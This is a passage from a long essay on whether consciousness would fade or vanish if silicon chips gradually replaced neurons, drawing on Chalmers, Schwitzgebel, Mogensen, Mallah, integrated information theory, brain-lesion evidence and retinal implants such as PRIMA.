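Damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is a possible test because many workspace theorists consider this area part of the network that ignites. Such damage does not generally make people blind. Some patients seem to need a longer interval between a brief image and a second image that masks it before they report seeing the first. The equation predicts this higher threshold for a partly damaged network. However, the patients might have become more reluctant to say that they saw something, a problem that also affects research on blindsight. A threshold that rises after damage is itself a graded effect, whatever happens in each act of perception.

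### Looking for a tipping point

The closer a network is to the bifurcation at which its activity collapses, the more slowly it returns to its active state after a small disturbance. This should distinguish it from a network that is merely weak. In the equation, recovery takes about seven times as long when 33 percent of the neurons have died as when none have. Chance fluctuations should also become larger and last longer near the bifurcation, so a patient close to it should have good and bad spells even if no more neurons die.

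Results in glaucoma vary more from test to test as the damage gets worse. But a patch of retina with few surviving cells would send noisier signals whether or not anything was about to collapse, so this variation alone is not a sign of a tipping point. Slower recovery from a brief disturbance would be stronger evidence. Researchers could disturb the vision of a patient whose visual cortex is degenerating, for example with a bright flash or a magnetic pulse, and measure how long it takes to return to its previous level. They would have to repeat the test many times as the disease progressed and see whether the patient's vision failed abruptly soon after recovery slowed.

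## If abilities fade by degrees, does consciousness?

Someone who loses the left half of the visual field is conscious of less than before, but it would be strange to call her half as conscious. The evidence from glaucoma and damage to the visual cortex concerns what people are conscious of. Whether being conscious at all also comes in degrees is a separate question, on which philosophers disagree.

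People often describe being conscious as having "the lights on inside". In *The Light & the Room*, Lee points out that the phrase can refer either to the light or to the room. The light stands for whatever makes a creature feel some way at all, and the room stands for how it feels. In these terms, a stroke that takes away colour vision removes something from the room, but this doesn't tell us whether consciousness itself can fade by degrees.

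### Degrees and borderline cases

A property comes in degrees if one thing can have more of it than another. It has borderline cases if some things neither definitely have it nor definitely lack it. A property can have either feature without the other.

| Property | Comes in degrees | Has borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| Belonging to the United Nations | No | No |
| Having money | Yes | No |
| Being a vehicle | No | Yes |
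| Being bald | Yes | Yes |

Most of these examples come from *Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023). A person with one penny has much less money than a millionaire but definitely has some (leaving aside oddities such as money in transit). Cars and bicycles are equally vehicles, but a motor home with its wheels off is a borderline case. Among men who are definitely bald, some have more hair than others.

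A gradual loss of the contents of consciousness is compatible with every row of the table. Even if being conscious were all-or-nothing, like membership in the United Nations, people could lose their sight patch by patch and remain fully conscious, just as a country can lose provinces and remain a full member.

The comparison with money also shows that consciousness could end at a definite point without a large loss. Schwitzgebel describes a visual field that shrinks to a tiny grey dot, which then disappears. If that dot was the person's last experience, they become unconscious when it disappears but lose very little. So someone who thinks consciousness is all-or-nothing need not accept Chalmers's suddenly disappearing qualia.

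### Five accounts of one recovery

A hypothetical patient, Anna, has her eyes open after a head injury but shows no sign of awareness. Over six weeks she begins to follow a mirror with her eyes, and her doctors change their diagnosis from unresponsive wakefulness to the minimally conscious state. Both diagnoses rest on behaviour and could be wrong, but in this example Anna really has no experience at the start and some at the end.

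In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued against ranking people on a single scale of consciousness. They reason, in a passage quoted in Godfrey-Smith's *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021), that to be conscious is to have a subjective point of view, which a creature either has or lacks. A mildly sedated person may be conscious of less than an alert one, but is not less conscious. On this account, Anna became conscious at some point during the six weeks and has since become conscious of more things, but not more conscious. Medical Xpress' *Changing our understanding of consciousness* (2016) reports that Hohwy thinks doctors should ask what such a patient is conscious of, for example whether she hears her family's voices or only meaningless noise.

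The case against a single scale of consciousness is strong. Suppose one patient follows spoken commands but is blind, while another watches visitors but understands no speech. It is hard to see what would make either more conscious overall. But consciousness could still come in degrees. Godfrey-Smith compares it to biological complexity. Organisms can't be put in a single order from least to most complex, because one may have a more complex body and another a more complex life cycle, but bodies and life cycles can each be more or less complex. He also thinks a point of view can be more or less definite, which Bayne, Hohwy and Owen deny.

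In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Lee (2022) argues that the main objections to degrees of consciousness fail, but that whether they exist depends on which theory of consciousness is true. He thinks most theories imply that they do. For example, if information becomes conscious by being available to many systems in the brain, Anna might become more conscious as information reaches more of them. She could then be slightly conscious in the fourth week and more conscious in the sixth, even if she was conscious of the same mirror both times.

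Everyday phrases such as "barely conscious" are weak evidence that consciousness comes in degrees, because they may only mean "barely awake". Carruthers, in *The Negative Semantic Argument*, accepts that wakefulness comes in degrees but insists that being half awake definitely feels like something. However, Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, argue that it makes sense to ask whether one creature is more conscious than another even when "conscious" refers to experience rather than wakefulness.

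According to Schwitzgebel, Jonathan Simon argues in *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017) that if "conscious" were vague, someone could describe a borderline case in a way that showed any competent speaker why it was borderline. Simon thinks a description of Anna's brain would not do this, because we can conceive of a being with exactly that brain and no experience. A description of how things seem to her would not do it either. If a sound grows fainter until she can't tell whether she still hears it, there may still be an exact moment when her experience of it stops. On Simon's view, Anna was either definitely conscious or definitely not conscious at every moment of the six weeks, even if no one could tell which.

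Schwitzgebel replies that Simon has at most shown a limit to our understanding of consciousness. When we try to imagine a borderline state, we ask what it would feel like, but a state that definitely felt like something would not be borderline. So our failure to imagine one is not evidence that none exists.

His positive argument starts from four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line separates conscious from unconscious systems, or some cases are borderline. Most people reject the first two. A sharp line is hard to defend because nearly every physical feature that scientists have proposed as the basis of consciousness comes in degrees, including how widely the brain shares information and how flexibly an animal learns.

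A gradual physical change might still produce a fairly sharp line, as when cooling water turns to ice at a particular temperature. But freezing changes many properties of water at once. If consciousness always began this way, many features of the brain and behaviour should always change together when it did. Schwitzgebel thinks the evidence from sleep and anaesthesia is against this, because people sometimes have experiences in both, and different brain networks can change at different times. A defender of the sharp line could say that consciousness switches on while little else changes, but then it would have hardly any connection with attention, memory or action, which is difficult to believe.

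The sharp line could instead separate no experience from a tiny amount, like the grey dot. Schwitzgebel doubts that a brain as complicated as ours generally passes through a state that simple. If Anna's recovery was gradual, he would probably expect her to have spent part of the six weeks in a borderline state. But his view requires only that borderline states exist somewhere, not necessarily in brain injury. A confused, dreamlike state would not be borderline, because being confused definitely feels like something.

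Carruthers agrees with Simon that experience cannot be partial, but he does not conclude that there is always a fact about whether someone has it. He identifies conscious experience with information that the brain makes widely available, as in global workspace theory. He thinks that in healthy adults this sharing happens either fully or not at all. In infants and some adults with brain damage, the theory applies only to some degree, and nothing in our concept of experience determines what degree is enough. So there might be no fact about whether Anna was conscious during part of her recovery. Carruthers says this doesn't matter at all, because once we know everything Anna can perceive, think and remember, there is nothing more to find out.

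Carruthers's view and Schwitzgebel's both imply that there may be weeks when "Is Anna conscious?" has no yes-or-no answer. But Schwitzgebel thinks consciousness is a real property without a sharp boundary, while Carruthers thinks that drawing the boundary would be a decision about words. Carruthers's claim that the question does not matter depends on experience being nothing more than widely available information. Anna's family, who want to know whether she was in pain, would need a strong reason to accept that.

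### Mogensen's reply to Chalmers

Mogensen uses borderline consciousness to avoid Chalmers's choice between fading and sudden disappearance. He assumes, for the sake of argument, a biological theory on which the vivid experience of the basketball game is a particular pattern of activity across the brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same and only its material changes. The activity definitely counts as brain activity when the system is nearly all neurons, and definitely doesn't when it is all chips. In between, it is unclear whether it counts, so it is also unclear whether the experience is still there.

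The system never has the pattern of brain activity that would make up a dimmer experience, so the person definitely never sees a pale pink uniform.

Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, a tiny piece at a time. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else.

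Some theories of vagueness describe this with degrees of truth. Suppose, for illustration, that there are many acceptable precise definitions of "brain activity", and that the share of active parts they require to be neurons is spread evenly between 30 and 70 percent. With 80 percent neurons, "Joe has the vivid experience" is true on all of these definitions. With 60 percent, it is true on three quarters of them, with 50 percent on half, with 40 percent on a quarter, and with 20 percent on none. As the share of neurons falls, the statement gradually becomes less true without the experience it describes becoming any less vivid.

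Joe then doesn't violate Chalmers's principle that conscious, rational beings can judge their own experience, because he is not definitely conscious. He may wrongly claim that he is, but Chalmers's opponents already accept that Robot makes false claims of that kind.

The main difficulty is that, on most theories of vagueness, one of the replacements must still end the experience. On each precise meaning of "brain activity" in the example, some neuron is the crucial one, though no single neuron is crucial on all of them. Some philosophers think that every vague word has an exact boundary that we cannot discover. If they are right, one particular neuron makes the difference between vivid experience and none.

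Mogensen argues that this would be less strange than Chalmers thinks. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes remain bright yellow until the sentence is illegible. An experience might similarly deteriorate as a physical process while still representing a brilliant red uniform. Joe would not be overlooking any fading colours, because people generally notice what their experience represents, not the process that represents it. The disappearance would be sudden but, unlike a bifurcation, would not depend on any particular equation.

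### How plausible is vagueness?

Mogensen's reply works only if consciousness has borderline cases. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find it intuitive that there are none. Mogensen answers that relying on this intuition comes close to assuming that biological theories are false, since anyone who thinks consciousness is a kind of brain activity should expect it to be as vague as "brain activity". This seems right, but it shows only that biological theorists are consistent in accepting borderline cases.

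His borderline cases are also harder to accept than Schwitzgebel's. When someone falls asleep, it is fairly easy to believe that there is no exact moment when experience stops, partly because so little seems to be left by then. But if the original person had a splitting headache, there may be no fact about whether Joe has an equally severe one or feels nothing at all. Nothing we know about patients suggests such a state, although it is unclear what would count as evidence of it.

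### Can one part of experience go alone?

His reply also depends on holism about experience and the brain. On this view, each part of a person's experience is conscious only because it belongs to a larger whole, and activity in one brain area is conscious only as part of a pattern that connects many areas.

Mogensen needs holism to rule out a case in which Joe loses all visual experience but still hears the crowd. One might expect this if a surgeon replaced all the visual neurons before any others. Joe would still claim to see, and Chalmers could object again that no rational person could be so wrong. Under holism, either Joe has the whole original experience, including its colours, or he has none of it, or it is indeterminate which.

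Some patients seem at first to refute the idea that experience depends on a pattern across the whole brain. If it did, one might expect damage to one area to affect every kind of experience. Yet M.S. apparently lost all experience of colour and still saw shapes, and people who lose all of V1 can still hear and feel.

Mogensen replies that when the visual cortex is destroyed, the surviving areas form a new pattern without visual information. That pattern consists entirely of neural activity, so the patient definitely has an experience, though one without sight. In Joe's case, the chips still supply visual information to the pattern, so its content is complete. The only doubt is whether the pattern still counts as brain activity.

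The reply is consistent, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose that chips have replaced one hemisphere, about half of Joe's cortex, and that this is enough to make it indeterminate whether he is conscious. Then it is also indeterminate whether he has a headache, even if all the neurons involved in the headache are untouched. If a surgeon disconnected the chips, all the remaining activity would be neural, and Joe would be like the patients who remain conscious after losing a hemisphere. Losing half of his working brain would therefore make it definite that he feels something. Similarly, sawing the gold off the statue leaves a piece that is definitely bronze. But this is easier to accept about what we call a statue than about whether someone is in pain.

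The loss of single abilities therefore doesn't refute holism, but it doesn't support it either. If visual experience depended only on local activity in the visual cortex, destroying that cortex would also remove sight and leave hearing. To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to find out whether a patch of visual cortex that is active but cut off from the rest of the brain still produces experience, and the patient could not report any such experience. Hemispheres disconnected by hemispherotomy in children are not a clear test either, because a hemisphere is large enough to have a whole pattern of its own.

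Mogensen directs another argument at Chalmers, who accepts holism with some qualifications. Some opponents of holism rely on Victor Lamme's theory that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. If that theory is right, people may have experiences that never become available for report. Healthy people could then be wrong about their own experience, which would weaken the principle Chalmers uses against fading. Mogensen accepts that someone could still reject holism for other reasons and keep the principle.

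### Less experience of the same quality

Bostrom suggests in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) that Joe has less experience of the same quality. This differs from Mogensen's proposal, though the two may sound similar, because on Bostrom's view Joe definitely has the experience, whereas on Mogensen's it is indeterminate whether he does.

Mogensen objects that this leaves either a conscious Robot or a sudden disappearance at the last replacement. The second half of this objection may not succeed. Suppose that after k of n replacements, the quantity of experience is 1 − k/n of the original. Each replacement then removes the same amount, 1/n of the original, even though the last one takes Joe from a vivid experience to none. Chalmers's complaint about a huge effect from a tiny change would not apply, at least if quantity is the right thing to measure.

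A more serious problem is explaining what a fraction of an experience would be. There is plainly more pain when two people have headaches than when one does, but it is hard to understand how one person could have a hundredth of a headache that is just as severe as a whole one. If the idea does make sense, a patient with reserve might lose some quantity of experience as neurons died, while their sight and their descriptions of it stayed the same.

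### What patients could show

Clinical evidence can help show whether a single scale of consciousness is useful. If attention, memory, perception and understanding of language nearly always recovered together, doctors could rank patients on one scale without losing much information. Several scales would describe patients better if these abilities often recovered separately. Neither result would show whether a scale measured consciousness itself or only abilities that conscious people usually have.

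Frequent tests and brain recordings during recovery could also show whether many functions return at the same time. If they all returned suddenly, that would suggest that consciousness begins abruptly in those patients. It would not show that borderline cases are impossible, and Schwitzgebel accepts that abrupt changes may be typical. A slow recovery in which functions returned at different times would make a sharp line less plausible, unless consciousness can begin suddenly while little else changes.

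No observation of this kind could show directly that a patient was in a borderline state. Suppose Anna recovers fully and her doctors ask her about the fourth week. If she remembers a haze of light and voices, she is remembering an experience, so she was definitely conscious. If she remembers nothing, she may have had no experience, had one and forgotten it, or been in a borderline state.

Schwitzgebel suggests that a well-supported theory of consciousness would help. If researchers knew how widely the brain had to share information for someone to be definitely conscious, and how little sharing left someone definitely unconscious, they could identify patients between those two levels. But they would have to establish the theory mainly from clear cases.

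## Does evidence from losing neurons apply to replacing them?

None of the patients described so far received anything in place of the neurons they lost. To apply to replacement, the argument from brain damage needs premise 2, which says that a part that could not support consciousness would be, for consciousness, like a dead neuron. But a chip would still send signals to other neurons, which a dead neuron cannot do. This difference is easy to miss because the premise sounds almost true by definition. If a chip contributes nothing to experience, it hardly seems to matter whether it is there.

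### Tissue and function

A lesion removes both neurons and their function, whereas replacement removes the neurons but keeps the function. So when a patient loses colour vision after a stroke, we can't tell from the case whether the cause is the loss of the neurons themselves or the loss of what they did. Chalmers relies on the same point when he says that a person's functioning also changes in drowsiness and other everyday cases of fading experience.

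When singers leave a choir one at a time, both the number of people singing and the volume fall. If a loudspeaker takes over each departing singer's part, the number of people singing still falls, but the volume stays the same. Premise 2 is plausible if experience is like the number of people singing, and false if it is like the volume. We can't learn which it is like by watching singers leave an ordinary choir, because there both fall together.

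Even if experience requires living neurons, replacing some of them would not have the same effect as losing them. Glaucoma kills retinal ganglion cells, which probably only supply the brain with input. If chips sent the same signals along the optic nerve, the visual cortex would be just as alive and active as before, and the patient should see normally. So glaucoma, which provides the finest measurements of gradual loss, is a poor guide to the effects of replacement. Lesions that cause coma by damaging a small region of the brainstem are also a poor guide if that region only keeps the rest of the brain active.

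A neuron can contribute to experience directly, by being part of what produces it, or indirectly, by affecting other neurons. When a neuron dies, both contributions end. Replacing it with a chip that can't support consciousness ends only the direct contribution, because the chip still affects other neurons as the original did. Premise 2 is therefore easiest to defend if it covers only direct contributions.

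### The same patients under rival theories

Philosophers who think function is enough for consciousness expect a perfect silicon copy of a brain to have the same experiences as the original. Others think living neurons are also needed. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, for example, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) describes Ned Block's related proposal that consciousness requires the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations.

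Let F be the hypothesis that function is enough, B the hypothesis that living neurons are also needed, and L the clinical results, which are roughly that small losses of neurons usually remove small amounts of experience. Bayes' theorem gives the odds between the hypotheses after someone learns the results:

P(F | L) / P(B | L) = [P(F) / P(B)] × [P(L | F) / P(L | B)].

Suppose someone is initially 40 percent confident in F and 60 percent confident in B, so the odds of F to B are 2 to 3. Both hypotheses imply that destroying brain tissue can remove experience, since a lesion removes both the function and the living neurons. If they also make the detailed results equally likely, the last ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 3, no matter how many more patients researchers study.

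The same evidence can strongly support the view that consciousness ends at death. *The Argument from Brain Damage Vindicated* (Gennaro and Fishman, 2015) uses it to argue that consciousness depends on a functioning brain and so cannot survive death. Someone who thinks the mind can do without a brain has no obvious reason to expect a lesion in one area to remove colour and leave shape, so the likelihood ratio is far from 1. But people need a functioning brain under both F and B, which differ on whether anything else could do the same job.

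### A conditional forecast

Hypothesis B doesn't specify whether experience would fade during replacement or stay rich and then vanish. Clinical results can change the relative odds of these two possibilities without changing the odds between F and B.

In the table below, Ruth and Omar both start 40 percent confident that function is enough. Ruth has no idea whether experience would fade or vanish if living neurons were needed. Omar finds Joe's mistake about his own experience hard to believe, so he thinks sudden disappearance is much more likely than fading. The probabilities assigned to the clinical results are invented. Hypothesis F gets 50 percent because it also leaves open whether patients lose experience gradually.

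| Hypothesis | Chance of the clinical results | Ruth, before | Ruth, after | Omar, before | Omar, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function is enough | 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 53% |
| Living neurons are needed, and experience would fade | 80% | 30% | 48% | 10% | 21% |
| Living neurons are needed, and experience would vanish suddenly | 20% | 30% | 12% | 50% | 26% |

Ruth is no more confident than before that function is enough for experience. But she now thinks that if it isn't, and the new parts contribute nothing, there is an 80 percent chance that experience would fade gradually, up from 50 percent.

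Omar does become more confident that function is enough, because the clinical results were unlikely under his favourite version of B. Chalmers's argument works best against someone like Omar, since the evidence counts against the way of resisting it that he preferred, and he already disliked the other one.

Omar could resist, however, by rejecting the 20 percent figure. He might think that experience ends when too small a share of the brain's active matter is neural. A lesion can't reduce that share, because dead tissue is not active and everything still active in a patient's brain is neural. On this view, experience could disappear suddenly during replacement even if patients' losses are gradual, so the clinical results need not make him more confident in F.

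The prediction can be fairly specific for some abilities. *On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which a classical computer circuit replaces the brain region responsible for colour perception. If such circuits can't be conscious, the person might lose the experience of colour while the brain as a whole works as before. The case of M.S., who lost colour vision after encephalitis but still saw shapes, suggests that the person would still experience shapes. Unlike M.S., the person with the circuit would pass every colour test.

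The order of replacement also matters. Mogensen notes that the scenario usually leaves it unspecified, and that readers may naturally imagine a surgeon picking neurons at random. Stroke patients are a reasonable guide to what would happen if the surgeon replaced neurons one region at a time. For random replacement, the closest clinical cases are widespread injuries and degenerative diseases, where it is much harder to tell what patients experience.

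Reserve probably wouldn't protect people during replacement as it does during slow damage. After slow damage, surviving areas may take over the work of lost ones, presumably because the signals they receive have changed. Chips would keep those signals the same, so surviving areas would have no trigger to take over. If living neurons are needed, people might therefore start to lose experience earlier during replacement than during a disease that kills neurons at the same rate. This is a reason to base the forecast on what patients lose soon after an injury, not on what they still lack a year later. The drawback is that early losses also include the effects of cutting off input to healthy tissue.

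### Mallah's partial brain

Mallah's *The partial brain thought experiment* describes a case between a lesion and a replacement. Someone removes parts of a brain without replacing them, but gives the edges of what remains exactly the signals the missing parts would have sent. Nobody could do this in practice, but if someone did, every remaining neuron would behave just as it would have in the whole brain.

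| Case | Living tissue | Signals to the remaining neurons | Work of the missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Gone | Gone | Nothing does it |
| Partial brain | Gone | Kept | Nothing does it |
| Chips | Gone | Kept | The chips do it |

Mallah uses a sum to show what a partial brain might know. A person with a whole brain adds 23 and 45, gets 68 and notices that there was no need to carry a one. A partial brain without the parts that deal with the units digits gets "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_". It also concludes that there was nothing to carry, and has no sense that anything is missing. It would always get the tens right without dealing with the units, because the imposed signals would include any carried one. With 27 and 45, for example, it would correctly get 7_.

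Mallah argues that consciousness could not stay the same as the partial brain got smaller, and that it would not plausibly vanish all at once. He concludes that it would become more and more partial, though he allows that what remained might also become fuzzier. His case against sudden loss rests on little more than plausibility, but clinical evidence can strengthen it. People with small lesions in the visual cortex usually lose only a small patch of sight. A partial brain should do at least as well, because its surviving neurons receive better signals than these patients' surviving neurons do.

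He also thinks the thought experiment undermines Chalmers's argument against fading. If the visual system is missing but the areas that form beliefs about experience are intact, the partial brain wrongly believes that it is seeing. Chalmers can fairly reply that the partial brain lacks a function as well as an experience. It cannot tell red from green, whereas Joe's chips do this perfectly. The partial brain shows that a system can be unaware of a missing part, but not that a system with every function intact could misjudge its experience.

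Mallah is a functionalist who argues mainly against an argument by Mark Bishop. Bishop imagined replacing the parts of a conscious computer with parts that run through a fixed sequence of states whatever input they receive, like a music box. He said Chalmers's reasoning implies that this system should stay conscious too. Chalmers replied that such parts would gradually destroy the system's beliefs, so nobody would be left with false beliefs about fading experience. Mallah points out that Chalmers's opponents can use the same reply, saying that silicon chips would preserve behaviour but gradually destroy belief along with experience, so Joe would not be mistaken about anything.

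Lesions can't settle whether belief depends on living tissue, because patients who lose beliefs also lose the functions that go with them. Bishop's music-box parts would respond wrongly if their input changed, which is a good reason to doubt that they support beliefs. But silicon chips would respond correctly to any input, so an opponent needs some other reason to deny that Joe believes what he says.

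### Searle's patient and new beliefs

In Searle's thought experiment, the patient feels his sight disappearing while he hears himself calmly report a red object. The shrinking area of experience fits the forecast well, since people with damage to V1 lose sight in much the same way. But the forecast doesn't support the idea that he would notice the loss.

When a stroke patient thinks "I can't see on my left," her neurons are receiving different signals from before, and she may have needed weeks of bumping into things to reach that conclusion. The surviving neurons in Searle's patient receive exactly the same signals as before, which is why Chalmers says there is "no room" in the system for the patient's amazement or his wish to cry out. Chalmers can just about imagine silicon turning a few experiences from red to blue. Turning a thought about a nice basketball game into the thought of being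 trapped in a horror film would be a far bigger change, and nothing in the brain's processing would correspond to it. Mallah's partial brain supports the same conclusion, because its remaining neurons also keep working as they did before.

Searle mentions another possible outcome, in which the chips work badly and the patient slowly becomes paralysed. Chalmers sets it aside because his principle covers only perfect functional copies. Lesions are the best guide to premise 2 in this case, because a chip that sends the wrong signals is a partial lesion.

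Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) make a prediction similar to Searle's. In *Position*, they argue that only a living system that produces and maintains itself can have experiences. They predict that replacing neurons with functionally identical silicon would cause progressive depersonalization, a feeling of detachment from one's self and body, while behaviour stayed the same. The person's thoughts might start to seem mechanical or foreign before experience stopped altogether.

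Bekkers and Ciaunica's evidence comes partly from people with artificial limbs, one of whom described using the limb as "fitting a dead thing to your live body". But an ordinary artificial arm doesn't send the signals that a living arm sends, so it may feel foreign because of its material or because of its signals. Evidence from lesions has the same weakness. Bekkers and Ciaunica also report that the brain responds more naturally when surgeons connect the limb to the patient's own nerves and muscles. They take this to show that living tissue matters, but better signals would explain it equally well.

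Their proposed test also has a problem. They say that if a person's behaviour and self-reports stayed the same after full replacement, this would be evidence against their theory. But self-reports are behaviour, so chips that preserved all behaviour would preserve the reports too. Such a replacement would then count against the theory even if the person had lost all experience, as the theory predicts.

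*Falsification and consciousness* (2020) treats this as a general difficulty. Researchers infer what people experience from data such as their reports, and compare this with what a theory predicts from the state of the brain. In what the paper calls a substitution, one system replaces another without changing the reports, but the theory's prediction may change and so conflict with them. The difficulty doesn't arise with brain damage because the damage usually changes what patients say and do, which is how doctors can map a scotoma.

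### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi, measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ is high when parts across the whole system strongly influence one another while each still does something distinct. Tononi and Christof Koch claim that a digital simulation of a brain would experience nothing, even if it included every neuron and synapse. The brain is full of feedback connections, whereas each transistor in a computer depends on only a few others.

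Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this commits proponents of integrated information theory to gradual fading. As simulated neurons replace real ones, Φ should fall little by little until hardly any is left. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) credits Cerullo (2015) with observing that the theory faces Chalmers's fading and dancing qualia arguments.

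On this theory, whether a chip is like a dead neuron depends on its wiring. In Shanahan's version of the usual scenario, tiny robots send each neuron's input to an external computer and return the computer's output. When two connected neurons have both moved to the computer, the physical connection between them is also removed. He needs this addition because Φ falls only if the feedback connections disappear. A chip that sat in the neuron's place and kept all its physical connections might contribute as much to Φ as the neuron did. The theory therefore does not strictly require living neurons, and premise 2 could be true of one kind of replacement and false of another that produced the same behaviour.

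The fading may also be less gradual in some respects than Shanahan suggests. According to the theory, a system is conscious as a whole only if no part of it has a higher Φ. Suppose that a whole brain starts with a Φ of 10 and loses 1 for every tenth of its neurons that a computer takes over, while a region that the robots have not reached keeps a Φ of 5.5. The whole brain is the conscious system until the computer has taken over 45 percent of the neurons. After that, the untouched region has the higher Φ and becomes the conscious system. The highest Φ doesn't jump at that point, but everything the person experienced through the rest of the brain disappears at once.

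The numbers are invented, and real brains may never behave like this. But a large lesion should be able to cause the same kind of switch, since it also lowers the Φ of the whole and can leave one region untouched. The patients described earlier generally lost the abilities served by the damaged tissue and kept the others. That is some evidence against such a switch, at least with lesions of that size.

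Shanahan then asks what would happen if the robots replaced Tononi's own neurons without telling him. "Twin Tononi" would go on defending the theory and insisting that he was conscious. Shanahan thinks that if Twin Tononi saw a scan of his simulated brain, he would give up the theory sooner than the belief that he was conscious. The real Tononi would have to say that his twin was wrong about being conscious. But neither man's claim to be conscious results from a measurement of Φ, and the same chain of causes leads both to make it. Shanahan sees no reason for supporters of the theory to trust one man's claim and not the other's.

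In another version, someone tortures the twin and then switches the original neurons back on, updated to match the twin's. Tononi would remember terrible pain that, according to his theory, nobody had felt. A person who goes blind for an hour usually remembers afterwards that they could not see. If the theory is right, a person who temporarily lost experience through replacement would have no memory of the loss, so memory could not provide evidence of it either.

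### From millions of neurons to one

A lesion that destroys a thousandth of the cortex kills about 16 million neurons, while each step of the replacement scenario replaces only one. This difference matters less than it seems to, because small lesions with small effects rule out a large effect from losing any one of the neurons in them, at least in an otherwise healthy brain.

The later stages of replacement are harder to learn about from brain damage. If chips had replaced nine tenths of the cortex, the remaining tenth would still receive normal signals. If a patient had instead lost nine tenths of the cortex, the signals reaching the rest would be very abnormal, and the patient might well be unresponsive for that reason alone. People who have lost a hemisphere show that half of the cortex can be enough for consciousness, but hardly any patients with less cortex than that are in a condition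 resembling the replacement scenario.

Neurons also die one at a time in healthy people, who notice no change, so ordinary neuron death may look like better evidence. This evidence does make it very unlikely that the typical neuron in a healthy brain is essential to a whole conscious ability. If it were, healthy people would often go blind or deaf without warning.

Failing to notice the death of neurons is weak evidence that experience stayed the same, because people can overlook the loss of half their visual field. These deaths also cover only the beginning of the series. If, for illustration, a person lost a billion of the cortex's 16 billion neurons over a lifetime, that would be about 6 percent. Someone who thinks rich experience would last until half the neurons were gone, and then vanish, would also expect the person to notice nothing.

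The turnover of molecules inside neurons is a closer natural parallel to replacement than the loss of neurons is. Chalmers points out that the molecules in a brain change constantly while its functions stay much the same. If experience depended on such details, he argues, it might be changing all the time without our noticing. But the new molecules are of the same biological kinds as the old ones, so someone who thinks consciousness requires living neurons can accept that this turnover doesn't affect experience and still expect that replacing neurons with silicon would.

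### A chip compared with a gap

The best case for applying clinical evidence to replacement assumes only that replacing a neuron with a chip removes no more experience than losing the neuron. Let d be the neuron's direct contribution to experience, and let s be the experience lost in the rest of the brain when the neuron's signals stop. The neuron's death removes d + s, while replacing it with a chip that sends the same signals but contributes no experience of its own removes only d. Replacement therefore removes no more experience than death as long as s is not negative.

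So if destroying a small piece of V1 leaves a tiny scotoma, replacing the same piece with chips should not black out the whole visual field. Even glaucoma fits this version, because a ganglion cell may contribute nothing directly, in which case replacing it would cause no loss. The value of s could be negative in a diseased brain, where signals from damaged tissue may disrupt healthy areas, but the replacement scenario starts with a healthy brain.

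An opponent should object to the argument's assumption that direct and indirect contributions add up. On Mogensen's holistic account, it is indeterminate whether a person with enough working chips experiences anything, but the same person would definitely be conscious if the chips were removed. Replacing neurons can therefore do more harm than losing them. Patients with brain lesions can't show whether this account is right, because a lesion leaves no foreign parts working among the remaining neurons.

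The clinical evidence therefore helps Chalmers more against some opponents than others. Opponents who think each part of the brain adds its own share of experience, as Searle's story of a shrinking field suggests, have good reason to accept the prediction of gradual loss. But those who think experience belongs only to the brain as a whole can reject that prediction without disputing anything doctors have observed.

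## What could implants and trial replacements show?

Nobody has replaced part of a person's cortex with chips that do the same work. The closest existing substitutes are electronic devices that take over from lost cells and let some deaf people hear and some blind people see. Philosophers have proposed an experiment in which a chip would take over part of a person's brain while the person checked whether any experience was missing.

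### Devices in the ear, eye and cortex

A cochlear implant does the work of lost hair cells in the inner ear. A processor outside the ear converts sound into electrical pulses, and electrodes inside the cochlea pass the pulses to the auditory nerve. Many deaf people can understand speech with one.

The PRIMA implant does a similar job for people with geographic atrophy, an advanced form of age-related macular degeneration. The disease kills the light-sensitive cells at the centre of the retina and leaves a blind patch where the person is trying to look. A surgeon places a silicon chip 2 millimetres square under the dead area. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and the glasses project it onto the chip in near-infrared light. The chip's 378 pixels turn this light into electrical pulses that stimulate the bipolar cells, which normally receive signals from the light-sensitive cells.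 Most cells in the inner layers of the retina survive the disease, according to *Simultaneous perception of prosthetic and natural vision in AMD patients*.

*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in 38 people with an average age of 79. The researchers tested 32 of them a year after surgery. Of the other six, three had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable. With the glasses on, 26 of the 32 (81 percent) could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before the operation. The average gain was about 25 letters. Without the glasses, their sight was no sharper than before, so the improvement came from the device. The surgery also led to 26 serious adverse events in 19 people, mostly in the first two months.

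Part of the gain came from the device's zoom, which could magnify images up to 12 times. Without zoom, participants' average acuity was about 20/417, almost exactly the limit set by the size of the pixels. The living neurons behind the chip were apparently using about as much detail as it could provide. The company that makes the device helped to fund the trial and analysed the data, and the trial had no comparison group.

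Vision through the implant is much poorer than ordinary sight. *Brain–Computer Interfaces* reports that the first five people with the implant saw white or yellow patterns in areas that had been dark. *Enhancing Prosthetic Vision by Upgrade of a Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant in situ* describes their new vision as monochromatic, though they could see shapes.

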